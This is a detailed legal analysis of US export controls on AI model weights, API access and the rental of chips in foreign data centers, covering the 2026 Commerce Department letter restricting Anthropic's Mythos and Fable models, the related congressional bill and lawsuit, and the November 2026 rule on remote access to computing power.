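BIS mainly argued that nobody can recall a copied file. A smuggled chip is a single chip that eventually wears out, but weights can be copied without limit, and whoever has them can also strip out the developer's safeguards. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organization that obtains the weights once and has the model's full abilities permanently. An API provider can end a customer's access to the model by closing the account.

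Weights also offer a way around the chip controls. A country that cannot buy enough chips to train a leading model could still run one if it obtained the weights, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

One objection is that training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of the threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to leading closed models of the time. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute, and a model can also do better by using more compute on each answer, which the entry did not count.

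BIS called compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's abilities and promised to consider better measures. It cited a general consensus that more compute produces better models, but only "given a fixed model architecture," and architectures change constantly. BIS also noted that closed developers had private methods that produced more capable models from the same resources. A better argument for using compute is that developers budget it before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether they will need a license, whereas they can only test a model's abilities once it exists. Compute is therefore useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but weaker as the sole ground for presuming that an export should be refused.

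The other objection is that strong open weights are available abroad, so a control on American models mostly hurts American companies. BIS accepted this for models behind the frontier and excluded them because, it said, they would keep becoming available from foreign sources. For the most advanced models, BIS argued that open ones were still less powerful. If that is right, the control delays other countries' access until open models catch up. Whether that delay justifies a worldwide license requirement depends on how long it lasts, and BIS gave no estimate.

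BIS's reasoning also did not resolve the problem of theft. By the agency's own account, developers already guarded their most advanced weights closely, so an adversary was most likely to obtain them by theft, which a license requirement would not prevent. The storage conditions would have made theft harder, but they applied only to weights sent abroad, so developers that kept their weights in the United States did not have to meet them.

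### Twenty-two months on the books

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive." Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule two days later. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and US allies had protested the rule in the preceding months.

The regulation remained in place after the press release, and repealing it took a long time. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Under BIS's published plan, the draft would have rescinded only "portions" of the rule and issued a simpler framework.

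Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine the press release. The department told GAO that the release only announced the start of a process. GAO disagreed in its May 12, 2026 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*. It found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that a blanket promise not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress.

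The license requirement was still in the regulations during this time, so a developer that wanted to put its weights in a foreign data center was protected only by a statement the department could withdraw. The law firm Pillsbury says companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

The uncertainty ended on November 19, 2026, when BIS deleted 4E091.

### What still applies to a transfer of weights

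Unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, but they no longer have their own entry on the control list, so they are generally EAR99. An American developer can therefore usually send them to a bank in Warsaw without a license.

By the same reasoning, an American developer generally doesn't need a license to send the weights of a leading model to a company in Shanghai that is not on the Entity List and has no military connections, though it would need one to send the chips to run the model on.

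Several rules still limit such transfers:

- **The recipient.** The developer needs a license to send weights to a company on the Entity List, or to an embargoed destination such as Cuba.
- **The use.** It also needs one if it knows that the weights will help to build missiles or chemical weapons, for example, or will go to a military-intelligence agency in certain countries.
- **License conditions for chips.** When BIS licenses chips for a Chinese company that rents out computing power, the conditions on transferring weights trained on those chips still apply.
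- **Is-informed letters.** BIS can use one to require a license for a developer's weights, even though they are no longer on the control list.

None of this normally applies to open weights, because the EAR exclude published technology and software, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting weights on a website that anyone can use counts as publishing them, but offering a download only to approved applicants might not. A developer that would need a license to send its weights to a listed company can therefore publish them without one, even though that company can then download them. The ban on US persons supporting weapons of mass destruction still applies.

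BIS also has a quick way to put weights back on the control list. Since 2012 the list has had a temporary category, 0Y521, for items that no other entry covers. BIS can use it for items that it believes give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that it wants to control for foreign policy reasons. The Y stands for any of the five group letters, so weights classified as technology would become 0E521. An item in this category needs a license for every country except Canada. The classification lasts a year, and BIS can extend it. If BIS does not move the item to a permanent entry before the classification expires, the item becomes EAR99 again.

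BIS used the 0Y521 category for AI in January 2020, when it added software that trains neural networks to recognize objects in satellite and aerial images. Unlike an is-informed letter, a 0Y521 classification is public and applies to every exporter. But BIS would have to specify which weights to control, and as in 2025, it would have to choose between counting training operations and finding a better test.

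## Whether use of a model over an API is an export

A company that sends model weights abroad exports them, even if it rarely needs a license to do so. It is less clear whether a company exports anything when it lets a foreigner use a model that stays on American servers. If it does not, most license requirements in the EAR cannot apply to an ordinary sale of API access. From 2009 onward, BIS held that similar services were not exports. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreigner could use two of its models.

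### Three opinions on cloud computing

BIS has stated its view mainly in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's questions about a situation the company has described.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) wrote its earliest advisory opinion on this question for a company that asked about cloud computing, in which customers store data or run programs on someone else's machines. BIS decided that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover this service, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

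The company also asked whether it became the exporter of results its customers downloaded. BIS said no, because the customer gets the main benefit of sending the results abroad. But a foreign customer cannot be the exporter either, since the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. Under this reasoning, if an engineering company in São Paulo runs a simulation on a provider's server in Virginia and downloads the results, neither the engineering company nor the provider is normally the exporter.

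BIS added that conditions on hardware can still limit who uses it remotely. At the time, nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use computers exported under one license exception, even over a network. This condition still applied when a computer's new owner used it to sell a service that was itself outside the EAR. BIS made an exception for clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a user was on.

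The January 2011 opinion dealt with foreign nationals whom cloud companies in the United States employ to maintain their servers. These employees may see controlled design files that customers have stored there, which would normally be a deemed export. BIS decided that the provider does not make a deemed export in this case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) traces this decision to the 2009 opinion, under which the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that the two opinions covered few scenarios and left the user responsible for compliance.

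The third opinion is the closest to an AI service. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerns customers who use an application in the cloud, with all its features, instead of downloading it. The company asked about encryption software that it needed a license to send to some foreign governments. BIS answered that those governments could use the software on a server in the United States without a license. The foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so the software stays in the United States.

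A hosted model works in much the same way. The weights and the program that runs them stay on the server, as the encryption software did, and the customer receives only the output. On that reasoning, selling a foreign ministry API access to an American model is not an export of software.

### What the opinions leave open

The comparison with cloud software is imperfect because users in the situation BIS considered in 2014 got their own data back in processed form, whereas a language model gives users information they did not supply. That information could include controlled technology. BIS allowed for this possibility when it wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context."

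Suppose a turbine manufacturer in Ohio fine-tunes a hosted model on its unpublished design files and lets engineers at its Indian subsidiary use it. If the files are export-controlled and the model reproduces a cooling design in an answer, then even though the model stayed on its server, the manufacturer has exported that design.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a general-purpose model produces controlled information that nobody deliberately put into it. The 2009 opinion suggests that the customer, who benefits from the result, is responsible, but BIS was writing about programs that process the customer's own data. The problem is smaller in practice because the EAR exclude published information, and much of what models learn comes from published text.

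The help that comes with a service can also be an export. In the 2009 opinion, BIS listed manuals, instructions and consulting that are not publicly available and teach a customer how to use the service. National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) calls such help a "minefield for the unwary." An AI company has little to worry about if its public documentation tells customers all they need to know. But if its engineers fly to Seoul to teach a customer unpublished methods for adapting the model, the company has to check what they are teaching.

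BIS also reminded cloud providers that the rules for US persons apply to services. A provider needs a license if it knows that its service will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. In 2021, BIS extended the license requirement to cover support for military-intelligence agencies in China, Russia and several other countries. An American AI company therefore may not knowingly help a Chinese military-intelligence agency through an API without a license, even if API use is not an export.

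The opinions also have limited legal force because they are letters about particular facts, and BIS wrote in 2009 that any deviation from those facts could lead to different obligations. Still, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that companies across the industry have relied on them and that BIS still had all three on its website in June 2026.

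### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic had held back Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from wide release. On June 9, 2026, it released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with added cybersecurity safeguards. Researchers at another company then reportedly found a way around the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to find software flaws. The company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

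Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had several calls with senior officials. A source told Fortune that Anthropic got 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat (*How a warning from Amazon*, 2026).

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before it exported, reexported or transferred the Mythos or Fable models to any country, or to any foreign person wherever located. Such a license covers particular transactions that BIS has approved, so it is poorly suited to a service with a large and changing user base. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according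 to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

The requirement also applied to companies organized abroad and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not to permanent residents of the United States.

Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. BIS had told cloud providers in 2009 that they did not have to ask about nationality. A provider that followed this advice would have had no records showing which users were foreign.

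The Commerce Department relaxed the requirement in two steps:

- **June 26.** Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time."
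- **June 30.** The department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

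The controls had lasted 18 days, and neither Anthropic nor the department ever had to prove in court whether API access is an export.

### Whether a model is "technology"

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for an item because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Both provisions apply only if there is an export, reexport or transfer. Section 4817 also requires that what is transferred be a technology, and section 744.22 requires that it be an item subject to the EAR.

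Rozenshtein separates three things that the government could have meant to control, with very different results for users of the API:

| Controlled thing | Does it leave the provider's servers? | Who would need a license to receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | No | Mainly foreign employees who handle them |
| Dangerous outputs | Yes | Foreign users who obtain such outputs |
| Any use of the model | Only the outputs do | Every foreign user |

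The weights fit the law best, and BIS classified some weights as technology in 2025. But a control on weights would not affect an ordinary user, who never receives them. Rozenshtein adds that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Lutnick referred to the "models" without saying which of these he meant. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The firm objects that technology has to be necessary for some other item, and Lutnick did not name an item for which Fable 5 is necessary. The EAR's definition of technology does list "models" as an example, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have referred to AI systems of this kind.

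Outputs are a more promising basis for the government. The control list includes technology for developing "intrusion software," meaning software that gets around a computer's defenses, although it exempts information that people share to report and repair flaws. If a model gives a user in another country such controlled information, and it is unpublished, the provider may well have sent technology abroad. This would justify requiring a license for those answers, but not obviously for unrelated ones, such as help with a tax form for a user in Lisbon. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick neither mentioned individual outputs nor identified the controlled items they might help to develop.

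Section 4817 also poses a procedural problem. It lets the department impose interim controls by informing a company that it needs a license, so the statute supports the form of the letter. But those controls are for technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, on what basis he had skipped it. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

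The department probably could not have relied on the control list instead. ECCN 4E091 was formally still in force in June 2026, but it covered model weights, and BIS had written that the entry placed no new restrictions on API access.

### Whether access is a "release"

Even if a model is technology, a provider exports it only by sending it out of the country or by releasing it to a foreign person. It is hard to treat use by someone abroad as an export because the provider sends only an answer and the model stays where it was. For a foreign user inside the United States, whether use is an export depends on what counts as a "release."

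In 2016, BIS explained that a release has to reveal technology. Seeing an item briefly does not necessarily reveal technology, and "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. *Harvard Law Review* applies this to Fable 5. The user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, so calling the exchange a release of the model is "a considerable stretch."

The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has said that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have copied abilities of its models this way. If a competitor can reproduce what makes a model valuable from enough of its answers, the government can argue that API access transfers the technology.

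*Harvard Law Review* answers with a comparison to object code, the compiled form of a program. With a lot of effort, an expert can recover something like the source code from object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. If the possibility of recovering source code does not make sharing object code a release of that source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model a release of the model.

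The comparison is good but imperfect, because people have distilled hosted models on a large scale, and the distilled model may be a useful competitor even though it does not contain the original weights. That could be a reason for Congress or BIS to restrict mass querying, but it is a weak reason to treat a single user's question as a release, since the user learns almost nothing about how the model works.

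*Harvard Law Review* also mentions the defense that Anthropic had published Fable 5 by offering it to the public, which would put it outside the EAR. This defense seems weaker because customers could only use Fable 5, not copy it or pass it on.

### A military-intelligence rule for the whole world

Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence agencies in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to require a license for every foreign person in every country, so civilian users such as a hospital in Toronto needed one on the same terms as a Russian intelligence agency.

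Some extension beyond the listed countries is reasonable, because an intelligence agency can open an account through a front company in a third country or pay someone there to pass on its questions. BIS routinely worries about this kind of diversion with chips, and API providers often know less about their customers than server sellers do. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis, but it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds, regardless of country or end use, "without precedent."

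Just Security similarly compares the letter with earlier is-informed letters to chip companies, which concerned specific counterparties. Under that practice, the department could have named suspicious customers or countries, or required better checks on new accounts. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company already prohibited access from China and that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. A general theory of diversion also explains very little about why the restriction would cover Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco.

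Rozenshtein says the department would instead have to argue that the safeguards were so unreliable that only a ban on all foreign access could keep dangerous outputs from reaching the wrong people. The legal question therefore depends partly on the technical question of how reliable the safeguards were, and the two sides disagreed about the facts.

### The government's case and its critics

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, gave the administration's account. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the problem, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He compared the risk to that of a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the tester found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

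Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the letter before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would not confirm or deny Amazon's role. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another Commerce Department body, which tests models.

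Kessler also said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval. This is a fair description of how BIS uses such letters under the EAR. It does not answer the four House members' question about section 4817, because that section's public process concerns what counts as an emerging technology.

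The government's strongest argument is that a letter takes effect the same day. If a model really gives anyone a dangerous ability, the government cannot wait a year for a regulation. The department can also withdraw a letter just as quickly, as it did here. Amodei himself had argued that month that the government should be able to block a model that outside testing finds unacceptably dangerous, though he also wanted protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

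Export law is nonetheless an odd tool for dealing with a weakness in a model's safeguards, because the weakness can be exploited just as easily by an American criminal, whom the license requirement did not cover. The department could not use export law to order Anthropic to stop serving Americans at home. They lost access only because Anthropic had no quick way to tell them apart from foreigners. A provider with better records could have complied fully and still left American users able to exploit the weakness.

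Critics also doubted that the department was applying a standard. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that both the US and the UK had reviewed the model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic was already in a court fight with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security noted it was unclear why the department had singled out one company. The public evidence does not show that the department acted out of hostility, but without a published standard, nobody outside the government can rule that out.

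At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

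A published control would have answered some of these objections. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the temporary 0Y521 category once it has identified which technical features of a model concern it, so that every developer would know the threshold. That would settle which models are controlled, but BIS would still have to explain why using one over an API is an export.

### The lawsuit by Legion LegalTech

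An American customer tried to get a court to decide. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued the federal government in Washington on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled it would seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claims a contractual right to use the model and argues that the department went beyond the Export Control Reform Act.

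The case, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, faces two obstacles that have little to do with whether Legion is right. First, Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the general statute for challenging federal agencies. A challenger therefore needs a harder argument, such as that the department had no power to act at all or that it violated the Constitution. Second, the department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so a judge may decide there is nothing left to rule on. Legion can answer that Lutnick expressly kept the power to reimpose them.

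Legion also argues that Fable 5 and its outputs are "informational materials." Congress barred the government from restricting these under the emergency powers law behind most US sanctions. This argument looks weaker than the one about the Commerce Department's authority, because the department relied on a different statute that has no such protection.

No ruling on these questions appears to have come out by early December 2026.

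### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS the power assumed in the June letter. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a House bill, would add "remote access" to the Export Control Reform Act alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The term would cover a foreign person's use of an item over a network, including a cloud service, from a different location than the item. The Secretary of Commerce would have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

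The definition covers any item under US export jurisdiction, not only chips, so it could apply to a model on a server in Oregon if the model counts as software or technology. The user does not have to be abroad. A French student in Chicago who sends a prompt to that server would also be using the item from another location. Under this definition, lawyers would no longer need to ask whether the exchange releases anything.

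The bill would also add the words "or remotely access (including the provision thereof)" to section 4813(a)(15), the paragraph that allows BIS to inform individual companies that they need a license to export. The four House members named this paragraph as a possible authority for Lutnick's letter.

Critics of the letter treat the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have this power. Rozenshtein says the House passed it because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign access to hosted software. The inference is sensible, and the change to the paragraph on informing companies strengthens it. But it is not conclusive, because one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

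The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senator David McCormick had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, and WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it as referred to the Senate Banking Committee. The House bill went to the same committee, and the Senate has passed neither.

BIS has meanwhile acted on rented computing power without new legislation. Its November 2026 rule requires a license for supplying chips to certain data centers abroad, so the requirement applies to the export of a physical item. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule does not entirely overturn the older position on remote access. BIS has not said that a customer who uses a hosted model receives an export.

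### Voluntary review before release

Most developers have not received an export control letter about their models, but they now have to consider that they might when they plan a release. On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers would then choose "trusted partners" together for early access.

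The order does not create a licensing system. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites section 3(c), which says that nothing in it authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting." An analysis in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a system without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress.

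OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early example of how voluntary review can work. On June 26, the day some partners regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. According to another report from The Next Web (2026), each customer was approved individually. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step toward wider availability in the coming weeks. Its CEO, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

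Kessler connected the framework to export controls at the July hearing, when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict how widely a model spreads, and that companies thinking of skipping the executive order's process now know this.

Several commentators concluded that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that events had confirmed its early reading of the order as a system of involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) blames the use of export controls against Anthropic for the change to de facto licensing. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, also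 calls the result a de facto licensing system.

The description captures the pressure on developers. A company may legally release a model without showing it to the government first, but it risks suddenly losing its foreign customers, and perhaps its American ones too. However, the arrangement gives developers less assurance than a license would. A license gives its holder permission to act, but Anthropic received its letter three days after releasing a model that the government had reportedly tested and approved.

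The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner still listed three open questions about the framework, which were what models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep their most sensitive tests classified but publish a threshold, based on computing power or abilities, that tells developers whether the framework applies to them. Without a published threshold, an AI company that wants to launch a new model in London and New York on the same day has to ask the government whether it objects, and can't check the answer against a published rule.

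## Renting controlled chips in foreign data centers

Since November 2026, BIS has had a rule on renting out chips, section 744.24 of the EAR, but it has not published one on whether API access is an export. The rental rule matters to AI companies that run their models in data centers abroad and to anyone who rents computing power to Chinese companies.

### How renting got around the chip controls

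Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, and customers run their own software on them. A Chinese AI company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them from a Malaysian operator that was able to buy and install them. The Chinese company would send its code and training data over the network and download the finished model. *美国纳管AI算力远程获取，海外数据中心出租算力将须许可*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost), says that access to a powerful enough cluster can be worth as much as owning one.

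The headquarters test did not normally prevent this, because the company receiving the chips was Malaysian. In opinions from 2009 and 2014, BIS had treated the remote use itself as a service outside the EAR. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar called such arrangements loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

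BIS says large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help with weapons development, cyberattacks, espionage and disinformation. By that reasoning, a Chinese company that rents the chips poses much the same risk as one that owns them.

### Who needs a license, and for which items

Under Section 744.24, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips needs a license if they know the chips will be used in a data center that provides "significant" compute to or for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. The rental contract itself needs no license, so the Chinese customer does not apply for one.

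Morrison Foerster lists the covered items:

- chips in 3A090.a and 3A090.b, but not the separate high-bandwidth memory in 3A090.c
- computers in 4A090
- the related ".z" items, such as 5A002.z and 5A992.z
- associated software and technology

The slower chips in paragraph .b are thus covered, but Nvidia's H20, which falls just below both paragraphs, is not.

The license requirement applies to data centers in any foreign country, including close US allies. An American cloud company that ships its own chips to Frankfurt needs a license if it plans to rent enough of them to a Chinese company. BIS's exclusion for American-owned companies applies to the separate requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, not to this one.

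The rule appears not to cover data centers inside the United States. If an operator buys a chip in Texas and installs it in Oregon, there is no export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country, even if the operator then rents the chip to a company in Beijing. BIS also describes the rule as covering overseas data centers.

The EAR's broad definition of knowledge applies, so a server maker in Taipei cannot ignore a press release announcing its Malaysian customer's large contract with a Chinese AI company. BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This check is wider than the license test. A German company with a Chinese minority shareholder still has its headquarters in Germany, but a supplier has to find out about the shareholder to be sure the parent is not Chinese.

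BIS will review applications case by case when a Chinese company would rent the chips abroad, but it presumes denial when the company wants them for its own data center there. Chinese companies may therefore find renting easier than owning, although a company supplying chips to a Malaysian operator, for example, must also satisfy the separate requirement for Malaysia.

### How many chips reach the threshold

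Compute becomes "significant" above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined processing performance of the chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

An operator can therefore provide at most 757 H100s without a license under this section. The H200 has the same TPP, so the same limit applies.

Newer hardware reaches the threshold much sooner. Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72, called the GB200 NVL72 and the later GB300 NVL72. Each chip in the GB300 version performs about 15,000 trillion dense operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000. The whole rack has a TPP of about 4.3 million.

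| Hardware | TPP of one unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | About 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | About 2.9 million | 5 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | About 4.3 million | 3 |

A company can still do useful work below the threshold. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would take about four months to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.1 405B, which required more computation, would take them about four years. 钛媒体 notes that leading models often need tens of thousands of chips, but that companies can still run models and do smaller training runs below the threshold. The limit therefore does more to stop Chinese companies from training the largest models abroad than to stop them from renting chips there.

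TPP also measures speed, not total work, so an operator exceeds the threshold by renting out 800 H100s for a weekend but not by renting out 700 for a year.

Operators with several Chinese customers have to decide whether to combine those customers' compute when applying the threshold. Two customers with 400 H100s each are below the threshold separately but above it in total. Morrison Foerster describes the test in terms of compute for "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries, while the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to compute for "an entity." Combining the customers' compute is safer until BIS clarifies this.

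### Linked data centers

BIS counts chips in "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough for facilities to be counted together. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta, and the operator's software assigns jobs to whichever site has room, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the supplier needs a license.

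If the two sites really operate separately, each stays below the threshold. That split would hurt a company training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results during training. It would matter much less to a company running a finished model, which can put a complete copy at each site. The rule on linked sites is therefore likely to restrict training more than running finished models.

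Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS could count the sites together, and to consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest. Separating it may leave chips idle, since an operator normally fills spare capacity with whatever work is waiting.

### Changes of use and foreign-made equipment

The license requirement can also arise after the chips have been delivered. Suppose an operator in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, then loses some of those customers a year later and offers 1,000 of the chips to a company in Hangzhou. The exporter did not know this would happen and did not need a license under section 744.24. The operator now needs one because the change of use is an in-country transfer. According to BIS, the duty to get the license falls on the data center's owner or operator, or on another party making the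 transfer.

The same duty applies to operators who took no part in the original export, such as someone who buys used chips from a bankrupt data center.

Suppliers also can't rely on the de minimis rule, which usually exempts foreign-made goods with a small share of US parts. For example, a German company might build data centers in shipping containers, with US-origin chips making up 20 percent of each container's value. That share is below the 25 percent limit for most destinations, so the container would normally be exempt. Under section 744.24, however, the chips inside remain covered if someone in the supply chain knows of the forbidden use. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision.

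### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products a shopper sees or the next video in a feed. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese-owned company can therefore rent thousands of H100s in Singapore to rank the products in its shopping app without triggering section 744.24.

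钛媒体 notes that generative AI does not qualify for the exception. If the app's owner uses the same chips at night to train a chatbot, the operator needs a license once the chips used for training exceed the threshold.

Keeping the two uses apart could be difficult. A chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, and a cloud operator often cannot see what its customer's software does. Some recommender systems also use language models to interpret product descriptions or users' comments. BIS's reason for the exception supports a narrow reading that covers systems built to rank things, rather than every model a retailer owns. An operator that relies on the exception should at least get a written description of the workload and investigate changes that do not match that description.

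### The deadline for existing customers

Data centers that were already providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies when the rule came out must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, 2026 (by February 17, 2027) to continue. This deadline is separate from the 30-day grace period for chips already on their way.

BIS wrote that operators must "obtain" a license by then, so applying by then is not enough. A 1995 executive order gives US agencies up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not have an answer in time.

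BIS says operators that continue without a license "face future export restrictions." An operator that cannot buy new chips or spare parts would soon lose customers to one that can. BIS also says it may put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them.

The public can comment until January 19, 2027, four weeks before the deadline. Morrison Foerster sees the threshold and the method of adding up data centers as key issues for industry to raise. BIS can change the rule in response to comments, but operators would be unwise to plan on a change.

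### Whether the earlier rentals were legal

BIS presents the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls." BIS also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. That status still matters because US authorities generally have five years to bring a case over an export violation.

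Part of the dispute is over the word "for." BIS says exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips abroad "for" companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. If a Malaysian operator ordered 5,000 H100s because a Chinese company had agreed to rent all of them, BIS could argue that the chips were for the Chinese company. On that reading, the supplier would have needed a license even though the operator owned the chips.

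Wiley describes the earlier law differently, saying that before this rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access to users in places where the chips themselves would have needed a license. BIS's conduct supports this. In its October 2023 chip rule, BIS said it was worried that China could use cloud services to undermine the controls and asked the public how to respond, which it would hardly have needed to do if the existing rules already covered ordinary rentals. The new threshold also supports Wiley's reading, because an agency that thought all such rentals were illegal would not normally announce that up to 757 H100s are acceptable.

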